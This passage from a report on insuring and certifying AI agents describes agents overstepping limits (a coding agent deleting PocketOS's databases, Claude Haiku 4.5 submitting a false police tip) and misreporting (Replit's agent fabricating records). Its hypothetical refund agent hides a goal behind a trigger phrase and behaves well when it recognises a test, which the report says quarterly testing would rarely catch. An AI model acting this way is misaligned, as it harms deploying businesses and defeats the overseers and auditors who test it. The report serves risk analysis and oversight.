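The design also requires someone to determine which decisions were wrong. Checking all 20,000 applications would cost much of what the tool saves, so the parties might check only 500. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain five errors on average, but there is about a 13% chance it would contain eight or more. The measured rate would then be at least 1.6%, and the insurer would owe money for a tool that had worked as agreed. A larger sample would make such a mistaken payout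 less likely but would cost more to check.

Basis risk is the gap between a parametric payment and the actual loss. Suppose the tool makes only 150 errors, but one of them lets through a fraudulent loan of $400,000. The lender gets nothing, because the error rate is below 1%. In another quarter, the lender might receive $50,000 for errors that did no harm because its employees caught them in time.

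A policy of this kind would help the retailer in one respect, because it would pay regardless of the refund agent's goals. If an agent with a hidden goal grants 20,000 wrong refunds in a month with about 83,000 conversations, its error rate for that month is roughly 24%, which even a sample of a few hundred live conversations would reveal. But if the contract measures accuracy on a fixed set of test conversations, they probably won't include the trigger phrase, and the measured error rate won't change. A single $1.6 million payment to the wrong account would barely affect the error rate under either method.

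### Cover for losses and lawsuits

Other insurers pay for the damage an AI system does, or for the lawsuits that follow. Armilla began in 2023 with a warranty on AI products, and by 2025 it was selling a policy backed by Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates take on risks. Armilla is a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies while others carry the risk. Its policies combine both kinds of protection, covering underperformance as well as hallucinations, inaccuracies and regulatory violations, up to a limit of $25 million. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* predicted that dedicated policies such as Armilla's would become common if more insurers followed Berkley.

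AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, insures each customer for up to $50 million. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. A vendor can use such a policy to reassure its own customers, but the policy primarily protects the vendor. Liability insurance generally pays what the policyholder legally owes. If the vendor's contract caps damages at a year's fees, a $50 million policy normally does not entitle a customer with a larger loss to more than that.

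Testudo launched a policy in January 2026 for a different group, companies that use generative AI they bought from others. It covers third-party claims over financial loss from errors in AI outputs, intellectual property infringement, defamation, injury, property damage and disclosure of protected information. The policy is claims-made, so it generally covers claims brought during the policy period. According to Big "I", Testudo planned not to insure AI developers or vendors, and promised buyers that it would not conduct "invasive, time-consuming audits". Without such audits, the policy is easier to buy, but Testudo learns less about the system it insures.

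Cowbell's policy, announced in November 2026, has the broadest published trigger. Besides the events that concern authority and approval, its "AI Incident" includes data exposure, manipulation by outsiders, "unstable behavior", algorithmic discrimination and model drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. Insurance Journal lists what the insurer may pay for:

- investigating and containing the incident, and preserving evidence
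- correcting or withdrawing inaccurate output, and notifying the people who received it
- funds lost in transactions
- unauthorized usage charges, for example when an agent enters a loop
- charges that outsiders run up with stolen credentials
- legal defense, damages and, where the law permits, fines

The announcement doesn't make clear whether the policy covers lawsuits over purely financial losses. It lists claims by others for discrimination, copyright and trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage, but not for a purely financial loss like the one Air Canada's passenger suffered. Bacudo relays a scenario from Cowbell that suggests broader cover. A bookkeeping firm's agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates, and the clients sue the firm over the penalties. Cowbell says the policy is meant for incidents like this one, so either the list is incomplete or another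 part of the policy applies.

Cowbell sells the policy on a non-admitted basis. In the US, non-admitted insurers generally do not need state approval for their policy wording, which lets them offer new cover quickly, but state guaranty funds usually will not pay claims if such an insurer fails. Non-admitted policies may be the only replacement available to some buyers. Trades Coverage found no stand-alone product from an admitted insurer that restores the cover contractors lose under the new exclusions.

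Harbor, a startup that announced $10 million in funding in October 2026, combines insurance with software. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), the software finds every agent a company runs, measures each one's risk, and measures it again when the agent's model, tools or data change. It also checks each decision against the company's rules and blocks those that break them. Harbor then insures the remaining risk.

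This check could help even if nobody detects the agent's hidden goal. If the retailer allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase, software that reads the purchase date from the order database can block a late refund whatever phrase the customer used. The check is weaker when it depends on information from the agent, or when nobody can state the rule precisely. Harbor argues that an insurer has "every reason to make the measurement rigorous" because it pays for the losses. But Harbor does not name an insurer in its announcement, and a startup with $10 million is unlikely to bear large losses alone.

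| Product | What leads to payment | Who carries or sells the cover | Reported limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure | Measured performance falls below an agreed level | Munich Re, also with Mosaic | Up to €15 million with Mosaic |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations, inaccuracies, regulatory violations | Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | AIUC | Up to $50 million |
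| Testudo | A claim over AI outputs during the policy period | Testudo, through Lloyd's | Not for AI developers or vendors |
| AXA XL endorsement | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the AI Act | AXA XL | Not for users of other companies' AI services |
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident" | Cowbell | US small and medium-sized businesses; no limit in the announcement |
| Harbor | An agent fails or causes a loss | No insurer named | No limit in the announcement |

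Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need coverage limits ten to a hundred times higher than the current maximum of $50 million. Any of the published limits would be enough for the retailer, but it is harder to determine which causes of loss the policy excludes.

### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of the upstream model (the one the model provider trained), including hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of the models that businesses reach through an API, so one defect could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Even a careful policyholder cannot prevent such a defect. The paper compares the clause to existing exclusions for business lost because a supplier's operations have stopped.

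An insurer can base the exclusion on the cause (the model was at fault) or on the event (one failure harmed many customers). Salangsang says some insurers already use the event version, and Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Claims Journal that parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for systemic events. Under the event version, whether the retailer gets paid for a failure depends on how many other companies suffered the same one, which the retailer cannot know when it makes its claim.

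An exclusion for any loss caused by an upstream failure conflicts with what insurers advertise. Hallucinations are among the main reasons to buy a dedicated AI policy, and Armilla says it covers them, but they usually originate in the underlying model. If a policy covered hallucinations and also excluded upstream failures "such as hallucinations", a court would have to decide what the policy covered. Buyers should therefore read the two clauses together.

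It is also hard to tell whether the model was at fault. Suppose the retailer's agent refunds a purchase made 45 days earlier, although the rules allow only 30. The model may have miscounted the days. The retailer may have uploaded last year's rules, which allowed 60. The vendor may have instructed the agent to be generous with regular customers, or the order database may have returned the wrong date. The retailer sees the same wrong refund in each case, but the exclusion applies only if the model miscounted.

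An investigator needs a record of which version of the model the agent used, the instructions and documents it received, and what each connected system returned to separate these explanations. If the record shows that the agent had the right rules and the right date, the model probably caused the error. The investigator could then run the same input through the same model several times to see whether the error recurs, if the provider still offers that version. The insurer and the retailer might still disagree about whether the vendor should have added a check for such an obvious mistake. If it should have, the loss has two causes, the model's error and the missing check.

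Without logs, according to Trout and colleagues, the exclusion only moves the uncertainty from the policy to the claims process. In US courts, the policyholder generally has to show that the policy covers a loss, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. Missing logs may therefore hurt the insurer more than the policyholder, unless the policy makes good logs a condition of payment.

Good logs could weaken the policyholder's claim if the model has a hidden goal. In the refund case, they would show that the retailer's rules were correct, the vendor's instructions were clear, and the agent ignored both whenever a certain phrase appeared. This would be strong evidence that a defect in the model caused the loss. This clause excludes such losses, so the retailer would receive nothing even though it had done everything right.

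### When an agent deceives or disobeys

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent had broken its safety rules and used a credential with too many permissions. Salangsang uses the case to show how poorly existing policies fit. A cyber policy might not apply because the credential was valid and there was no attacker, and an insurer could classify the agent's actions in several ways.

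An AI agent's unauthorized actions could be treated as a security failure. In 2025, Erin Kenneally asked whether a company that provides an AI tool would be covered by its network security liability policy if customers sued over unauthorized access or data destruction by its agents. Hinton (2026) returns to this question in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*. QBE's statement suggests that the policy could provide cover if the agent's actions lead to a conventional cyber incident. Cover also depends heavily on definitions, and CSIS cites a post-mortem, written with input from about 700 security chiefs, that advised them to check how their policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an agent's unauthorized actions.

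An E&O insurer might treat the agent's behavior as an error. According to Big “I”, Testudo covers "negligent acts, errors, omissions, misstatements, or misrepresentations arising from AI outputs". An agent's lie to a customer looks like a misrepresentation under that wording, whether or not the agent can intend anything. A deleted database is less clearly covered, because the harm came from an action, and a lawyer could dispute whether an action is an output.

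Soubra told Claims Journal that some insurers might put the loss outside cyber insurance when an agent "acting as designed" makes a costly decision on its own. It can be unclear whether an agent was acting as designed. PocketOS's agent broke its rules, so it presumably was not. An agent with a hidden goal is harder to classify, because its training produced the behavior but nobody designed it to behave that way.

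An insurer might also argue that the act was intentional. The standard CGL form excludes injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured", and many professional policies exclude dishonest or fraudulent acts. This is probably the weakest argument for refusing a claim, because the insured is the company, and a company that does not know about its agent's goal neither expects nor intends the result. Courts sometimes attribute a senior executive's knowledge to the company, but an AI agent is not an executive. The argument is stronger if managers had seen the agent misbehave and kept using it.

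Cowbell avoids most of this debate by listing the events that trigger coverage. Besides the conditions on scope and approval, the trigger includes an agent's failure to operate within established controls, which probably describes what PocketOS's agent did. This wording is the most useful among the products above for a company worried about hidden goals, because the trigger does not depend on why the agent acted. The retailer would still need controls that the agent could violate, or it would have to rely on the provision for inaccurate output or unstable behavior.

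Under most other policies, the treatment of a hidden goal depends on where the goal came from:

| Origin of the hidden goal | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| An attacker planted a trigger in the training data | Manipulation by an outsider, which a cyber insurer is most likely to recognize |
| The model provider's training produced it by accident | A defect in the underlying model, which an upstream exclusion would remove |
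| The vendor's own further training produced it | A software error, which the vendor's technology E&O policy might cover |

The retailer sees the same refunds in all three cases and may never learn which one applies. Each insurer has a reason to favor an explanation that would make another insurer pay.

An agent that falsifies its records, as Replit's did, can also delay the discovery of a loss. If a customer makes a claim after the retailer's claims-made policy has ended, the retailer generally needs a later policy that covers the earlier error.

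An insurer can contest a policy if the applicant gave a materially false answer on the application. Companies therefore have to disclose the problems they know about if the insurer asks, which favors companies that haven't looked for problems unless insurers reward testing. For example, a retailer that tests its agent for hidden goals and reports something strange may face a higher premium or a new exclusion. If it had never run the tests, it could have truthfully answered that it knew of no serious problem with the agent.

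## What certification standards require and test

An insurance application gives a company little reason to look for faults in its agent, but some certificates provide one by requiring outsiders to test the agent first. A buyer who asks for proof of good practice in late 2026 will probably hear about ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, and AIUC-1.

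### Four standards and what they assess

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews that an organization uses to manage its AI. Certification bodies audit companies against the standard, and accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, reports that the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024.

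The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary advice on how to govern, map, measure and manage AI risks. NIST does not certify anyone against it, so a vendor that says it "follows NIST" is describing its own practice.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs the STAR for AI program, in which companies assess themselves or hire an outside assessor, using a catalog of controls with 18 domains. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* explain how a company that trains models should meet each control, and its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* do the same for auditors of companies that only buy AI. The first control requires a company to write, approve and apply audit policies, and to review them at least once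 a year. An auditor can check most of that from documents and meeting minutes, without running an agent.

AIUC-1 is a 2025 certification for individual agents. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, describes it as an attempt at a "SOC 2 for AI agents". Software companies commonly show customers a SOC 2 report as evidence of good security, but SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

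| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | International standards bodies | US government agency | Industry association | Startup that also sells insurance |
| Object assessed | The organization's management of AI | None (guidance only) | The organization's controls, by its role in the supply chain | A named agent |
| Audit | Accredited certification body | None | Self-assessment or outside assessor | Auditor accredited by AIUC |
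| Tests of the AI | The organization chooses its own | Recommended | Depend on the control | Outside tests at least every three months |
| Maximum error rate | None | None | No general figure | None in the published requirements |
| Revision | Review every five years | Formal review due by 2028 | Numbered versions | Quarterly |

The ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 audits are complementary. Schellman, an audit firm that works with both standards, recommends them together, though it earns fees from each. Zeltser, who earns no fees from either, also tells buyers to check for both, because a well-tested agent can come from a badly run company.

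### Invented answers under each standard

Suppose the retailer's agent tells a shopper that the store accepts returns for 60 days, when the store's rules allow 30. Air Canada lost its case over a similar mistake.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether the vendor had identified false answers as a risk, made someone responsible for managing that risk, defined tests and kept the results. The vendor sets its own criteria. If it decided that one false answer in 50 was acceptable and documented why, the auditor could object to the reasoning, but the standard sets no maximum rate.

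NIST calls the problem "confabulation" in the profile for generative AI that it added to its framework in July 2024, and suggests ways to measure and reduce it. These suggestions are voluntary. The Cloud Security Alliance assigns controls to each of the model provider, the vendor and the retailer, which could help establish who was responsible for preventing the false answer.

AIUC-1 is more specific. Its control D001 requires the vendor to "implement safeguards or technical controls to prevent hallucinated outputs". According to the standard's text of 15 July 2026, which accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, the vendor should check factual accuracy, for example by flagging low-confidence answers. It should also validate its sources, for example by requiring citations for factual claims. Showing users confidence levels and disclaimers is optional.

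According to Prediction Guard, which sells software for this purpose, the evidence for D001 includes "code or configuration showing groundedness validation" (item D001.1). A groundedness check compares a drafted answer with a trusted source before anyone sees it. In the example, the agent drafts "60 days", the check retrieves the retailer's returns policy, finds "30 days", and blocks the answer or sends it to an employee. Prediction Guard calls its own check probabilistic, so some false answers will get through. A check would also approve an outdated answer if the policy it retrieved was equally out of date.

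D002 requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months. E003 requires a plan for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss. The plan must name the people in charge and include help from lawyers or insurers where needed.

None of the three sets a maximum error rate. If outside testers ask the agent 500 questions and it invents ten answers, the vendor has to record the result and track the repairs, but the requirements do not specify whether a 2% error rate passes. AIUC may apply its own thresholds when it evaluates an agent, but a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell an agent that invents 2% of its answers from one that invents 0.1%. At a million conversations a year, with one factual question in each, those rates would produce 20,000 and 1,000 false answers.

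Because the groundedness check runs on every answer, it could catch a false statement by the agent with a hidden goal, even when a customer has used the trigger phrase. But it checks only statements, so it would miss the problem if the agent told the customer the correct rule and then paid the refund anyway.

### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC first selects the requirements that apply to an agent, based on its capabilities, architecture and intended setting. The July 2026 text contains 51 active requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Several are optional, including ongoing monitoring of risk categories, human review of high-risk outputs, and letting users stop the agent in real time, so two agents with the same certificate may not have the same safeguards.

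Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide which product, tools and data flows to submit. Buyers should ask exactly what the audit covered, including the model versions, because the certificate may describe a configuration the vendor no longer sells.

The vendor then collects evidence for each requirement. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund, which is also the retailer's problem. The vendor shows the configuration that limits the agent to approved tools (D003.1), the limits on the rate or value of transactions (D003.2) and the records of each tool call (D003.3). Human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4) is an optional, supplemental control.

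The transaction limit could matter more to the retailer than any test result. A limit of 500 refunds a day would have cut the day's loss in the earlier example from $1.6 million to $40,000, whether a miscounted date or a hidden goal caused it. The standard doesn't say how low the limit should be, and a vendor with busy customers has reason to set it high.

The standard requires vendors to appoint qualified third parties for testing and keep records of their independence. In practice, AIUC conducts the recurring technical evaluations itself. It is independent of the vendor, but it also wrote the standard. Fieldguide (2026), which sells an AI platform for auditors and obtained the certificate in May, says the process involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

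An accredited outside firm audits the applicable controls. AIUC then reviews the material and makes the final decision on issuing the certificate. The vendor must undergo a reassessment every year and technical tests at least every quarter in between. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

If the vendor replaces the underlying model the day after a quarterly test, the retailer's agent might handle 250,000 conversations before outsiders test it again. Requirement E004 makes the vendor formally approve such changes, including any that move performance on its evaluations by about 10% in either direction, and C002 requires internal tests before deployment, but the vendor does both itself. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, AIUC recommends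 targeted reassessment whenever the model, prompts, tools or agent's permissions change materially. A deployer could write that into its contract.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, and the next release after July was due on 15 October 2026. Frequent revision lets AIUC respond to new kinds of attack within months, whereas ISO might take years. But two vendors certified in the same year may have met different requirements, so a certificate is more informative if it states which release the agent met.

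### What the tests measure

Six requirements call for outside testing, all at least quarterly.

| Requirement | What the testers look for |
|---|---|
| B001 | Whether hostile inputs can make the agent misbehave |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as angry replies, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception |
| C011 | Answers on subjects outside the agent's purpose, such as politics |
| C012 | Other high-risk outputs listed in the agent's own risk taxonomy |
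| D002 | Hallucinations |
| D004 | Tool calls that exceed the agent's authority, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its scope |

B001 is the closest to red teaming. Its examples include prompt injection, jailbreaking (wording that gets a model to ignore its rules) and simulated malicious tool calls. The others mix performance evaluation with red teaming, depending on how the tester writes the scenarios.

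The requirements mention deception, but not sabotage, hidden goals or evaluation awareness. They list deception as a kind of harmful output, alongside bias and offensive content, and suggest a filter that detects and blocks "deceptive information". This covers an agent that misleads a shopper about a product, but would not cover one that behaves well because it recognizes a test, since every output in the test would be accurate and polite.

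Running thousands of scenarios does not solve this. Suppose each scenario independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the phrase that triggers the refund agent's hidden goal. A tester who runs 5,000 scenarios has about a 0.5% chance of finding it, and four quarterly rounds raise that to about 2%. Testers have good reason to reuse scenarios so that they can compare results between quarters, but doing so would lower the chance. Scenarios based on past incidents also tend to cover failures that somebody has already noticed.

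B001 suggests that vendors draw on NIST's classification of attacks, which includes backdoors planted through training data. A diligent tester could take that as a reason to search for their triggers. But the standard's examples are all attacks on a finished agent, and a tester who ran only those would still comply with it.

A cautious customer could make better use of C012, which covers whatever high-risk outputs the risk taxonomy lists. The customer could press the vendor to list actions that appear only under unusual conditions, or behavior that differs between tests and live use, and outside experts would then have to test for them every quarter. The experts would need a method for doing this, and audits that look inside a model or examine its training take much more work than sending an agent test conversations.

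A simpler difficulty in testing for unauthorized actions is that somebody has to know what the agent may not do. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but a spam filter stopped it. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The agent was probably careless in finishing its assignment and had no hidden goal. A D004 tester working from the same list of prohibitions might have recorded no violation.

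AIUC's other proposals also focus on visible acts. The glossary it suggested to the Financial Stability Board defines an AI agent as software that "pursues an externally specified goal". This definition describes how an agent should work and doesn't cover an agent with a hidden goal. AIUC's proposed incident reporting scheme has categories for model failures and unauthorized actions, but none that would distinguish a single mistake from repeated actions toward the same goal. Investigators could still notice such a pattern by comparing reports, if the reports were detailed enough.

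AIUC also argues that overseers should not rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. It prefers execution records, which show what the agent received, which tools it called, with what permissions, and what happened. The argument is sound but incomplete. A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced the action, and an auditor who trusts it could gain false confidence. But execution records show only what an agent did, so the auditor has to infer why. If a model wrote that it was behaving well because it suspected a test, that statement would be worth investigating even if it proved nothing. AIUC would keep model-generated summaries of reasoning as supplementary "unverified explanations", and its standard lists reasoning traces among the things a vendor may log.

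The requirements on logs are weaker than a claims investigator would want. A vendor should log inputs, processing steps and outputs, and control access to the logs. Recording the full chain of an agent's actions is optional, and so is making the logs tamper-evident, which means that altering or deleting an entry leaves a trace. Tamper-evident logs look worth paying for, given that the Replit agent fabricated thousands of records.

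### No controls for model providers

AIUC-1 certifies agents and has no controls that apply to the company that trains the underlying model. Only a few requirements involve the model provider's safety work. Under requirement E006, the vendor assesses the provider's data handling, protection of personal information, security and compliance. For F001 and F002, which cover misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the vendor should supply results from the model developer's own tests.

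AIUC could use F001 and F002 as a pattern for a requirement on hidden goals. Vendors would have to obtain the results of any tests the provider has run for deception, sabotage and evaluation awareness, and say what they did about them. An auditor would then see this evidence, which no requirement in the July text ensures. The check would not be independent, because the provider would be reporting on itself.

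AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the foundation model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment has appropriate controls, which is a reasonable argument for testing the finished agent. A safe model can still do damage if a vendor gives it a password with too many permissions, as the PocketOS case suggests. But tests of one deployment cover a small part of what a model can do, and cannot establish how it will behave in situations the testers did not think of. If a goal arose in the provider's training, every certified agent built on that model could have it.

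In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani proposes a separate arrangement for the providers, in which frontier AI companies would own the mutual insurer that covers them. The companies would put their own money at risk, review each other's incidents and pool safety research, and the insurer would enforce standards on them. Each company would then have a financial reason to examine its competitors' models carefully, but could do so only if they agreed to show them.

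### The company behind AIUC-1

AIUC launched the standard in 2025. Its first large investment was a $15 million seed round led by Nat Friedman (Sourcery, *Nat Friedman Leads $15M Seed in AIUC*). *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company had raised $40 million. Neely draws on *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Latent Space podcast interview with AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist, who was Anthropic's first product hire. In Neely's summary, AIUC's premise is that lack of trust limits companies' use of AI more than lack of capability does, and that a coding agent that costs $20 can cause $200 million of damage. The damage figure is hypothetical, and no reported loss from an agent has come near it.

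In KPMG's announcement of its own certificate, AIUC says it developed AIUC-1 with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organization MITRE, and that its consortium includes more than 250 security leaders. The Alliance therefore helped write AIUC-1 and also runs one of the alternatives.

Many of the certified companies work in or near accounting. KPMG calls itself the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability, and Fieldguide's customers are auditors. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November BlackLine, which makes software for corporate finance departments, became the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified. Certified products and companies outside accounting include Intercom's Fin, for customer service, and the voice company ElevenLabs, which also bought AIUC's insurance.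 The claims to be first are partly marketing, because a company can be first in any category that is defined narrowly enough.

Accounting firms also supply the auditors. Schellman was the first accredited firm, according to Zeltser, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November after a provisional stage. On 19 October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's own framework, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until mid-January, according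 to the Journal of Accountancy.

The combined review may save a vendor time, since many customers ask for SOC 2 anyway. It also puts a large professional body's name beside a startup's. Whether it makes the agent tests stricter depends on who sets and runs them.

### Who pays for a bad certificate

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser considers these incentives the most consequential of three structural problems, and cites Zack Korman, who argues that they create a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

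Vendors choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for finding problems may lose business to one that promises a quick result. Zeltser says this has already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors face the same pressure, but an accreditation body that did not write the standard oversees them, whereas AIUC oversees the auditors for its own standard. The software-quality site arc42, in its *AIUC-1*, calls AIUC's standard a commercial initiative driven by a single small company.

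The founders answer that selling insurance gives them a reason to certify honestly, because AIUC directly bears the losses if it certifies and insures a bad agent. Neely goes further, arguing that "the premium becomes the audit" because an insurer that has to price hallucinations and data leaks will discipline vendors faster than a framework document can. The founders made their broader case for combining standards, audits and insurance in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution.

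The strength of this answer depends on who carries the losses. The two reported investments in AIUC total $55 million, and it offers each customer up to $50 million of cover, so a single claim at the full limit would use up nearly all the money raised. Other insurers or reinsurers presumably bear most of the risk, although the description of AIUC in KPMG's announcement does not name any. If so, AIUC resembles Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's syndicates.

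A rough calculation shows why the split matters. Let R be what AIUC earns from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, p the chance of a large covered loss, L the size of that loss, s the share that AIUC bears, and D the future business it would lose if people blamed the certificate. Certifying the agent is a bad bet for AIUC when

R < p × (s × L + D).

In a hypothetical case, AIUC earns $150,000 from an agent that has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million loss. If its reputation would not suffer, AIUC would have a financial reason to refuse the agent only if it bore more than 75% of the loss. If a scandal would also cost it $5 million in future business, that threshold would fall to 25%. AIUC could therefore have a good reason to be careful even when other insurers pay most of the claims, but that reason would be fear for its reputation, which rating agencies also had.

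Regardless of the split, the founders' argument applies only to certified vendors that buy the insurance, and only to losses that the policy covers. AIUC pays nothing when a certified but uninsured agent fails. If AIUC's policies excluded failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend, AIUC would also not pay for losses from a hidden goal that arose in the provider's training, so the insurance would give it no reason to look for one.

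Other insurers could still improve matters because they carry some of the risk, so they might inspect AIUC's test results before providing capital. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to encourage insurers to treat certain standards as a sign of quality, and possibly as a minimum condition for cover. They also ask industry bodies to accredit third-party auditors, which would remove one of AIUC's roles. But if insurers require a certificate before they have evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses, AIUC gains customers whether or not its tests work.

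AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, and its advice to regulators is more modest than much of the marketing around the certificate. It told the Financial Stability Board that certification shows conformity with specified criteria, and that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". *What is AIUC-1*, from the consultancy CompliancePoint, says that a certificate demonstrates that an organization "takes AI governance seriously". That may be true, but it describes the organization, while AIUC-1's selling point is that it tests the agent.

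### NIST's agent standards and licensed verifiers

A government standard for agents could reduce the dependence on one company. NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its web page was last updated on 20 April 2026, according to AIUC's citation. In 2025 NIST also released a draft Cyber AI Profile on where AI and cybersecurity risks overlap. Zeltser classes the profile as risk-management guidance, along with the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's definitions and lists of attacks have influenced AIUC-1, whose July text refers vendors to NIST's classification of attacks but cites no NIST standard for agents. Other organizations would also have to audit against any NIST document, because NIST does not do that itself.

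Some proposals would instead have states license private organizations to check AI systems, and give companies that pass some legal benefit. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate these organizations. A developer whose model was certified could have used the certificate as a defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The advantage over a purely private system is that the state could revoke the license of a verifier that passed bad products. But if the certificate turns out to mean little, the legal defense could make it harder for injured people to win compensation.

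On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In a critical commentary, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) says the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A board can order a serious audit, but the public, including a retailer choosing an agent, might not learn the result.

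Brinsa describes the disagreement in October as one over who reads the evidence, now that nearly everyone says they want AI certification. Licensing would settle who reads the evidence, but not what evidence verifiers must collect. If a license required only tests like those in AIUC-1, a verifier could follow the rules and still pass the refund agent with the hidden goal. A state could also require tests for hidden goals once it trusted a method enough to write it into law.

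## How insurers calculate a price for AI failure

Insurers need test results whether or not a state requires them, because they must set a premium before they know how much they will pay in claims for an agent's failures. A car insurer can start from past claims. It counts the crashes of thousands of similar drivers, averages the repair bills and assumes that next year will resemble the last few.

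### Why past claims are a weak guide

No histories of closed claims exist yet for AI agents, according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a paper by researchers in Hong Kong and Hangzhou. Trout and colleagues write that public databases of AI incidents rarely record the cost in dollars. Insurers have probably paid for some agents' mistakes under older policies that don't mention AI, but those payments are hard to find.

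A fuller record would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks agents can finish alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold over a one-year policy. By then the policyholder may well have replaced the model, connected new tools or given the agent more authority. Trout and colleagues also see signs that incidents are becoming rarer per use while the largest losses grow. If so, insurers relying on old claims would overestimate how often small losses occur and underestimate the chance of large ones.

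Industry averages hide large differences between companies. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models, the results varied widely, although the models were similar in age and ability. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the companies' safeguards. An insurer that based its prices on the average claims of such companies would invite adverse selection.

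### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues propose to fill the gap with test results. The lead author's employer, AIUC, would gain if other insurers accepted this approach. Their formula, which they call schematic, is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next three are factors near 1 that raise or lower it. Dividing the result by one minus the profit margin leaves the insurer with its chosen share of the premium as profit if claims turn out as expected.

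| Term | Meaning | Source of the number | Refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of one claim | Past incidents, similar losses without AI, red teaming | $5,000 |
| Probability | Chance that one use leads to a claim | Performance evaluations, until claims records mature | 0.1% × 2% |
| Exposure | Amount of use | Revenue or company size, ideally a count of actual use | 1,000,000 conversations |
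| System | The agent's design and safeguards | Underwriting questions, audits | 0.9 |
| Sector | Harm that errors can do in this industry | Underwriter's judgment | 1.2 |
| Accumulation | Causes that could hit many policyholders at once | Risk models, which are still immature | 1.25 |
| Profit margin | Insurer's share of the premium | Insurer's choice | 25% |

Insurers lack AI claims to work from, but they can estimate the severity of many AI losses from similar losses that didn't involve AI. A company that publishes someone else's copyrighted text faces much the same legal costs whether an employee or a chatbot copied it. Red teaming adds information about the worst cases, such as the largest payment that testers can trick an agent into making.

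Performance evaluations supply the probability. Unlike industry-wide records, they describe the system that the customer is running now, with its own instructions and guardrails.

### A price for the refund agent

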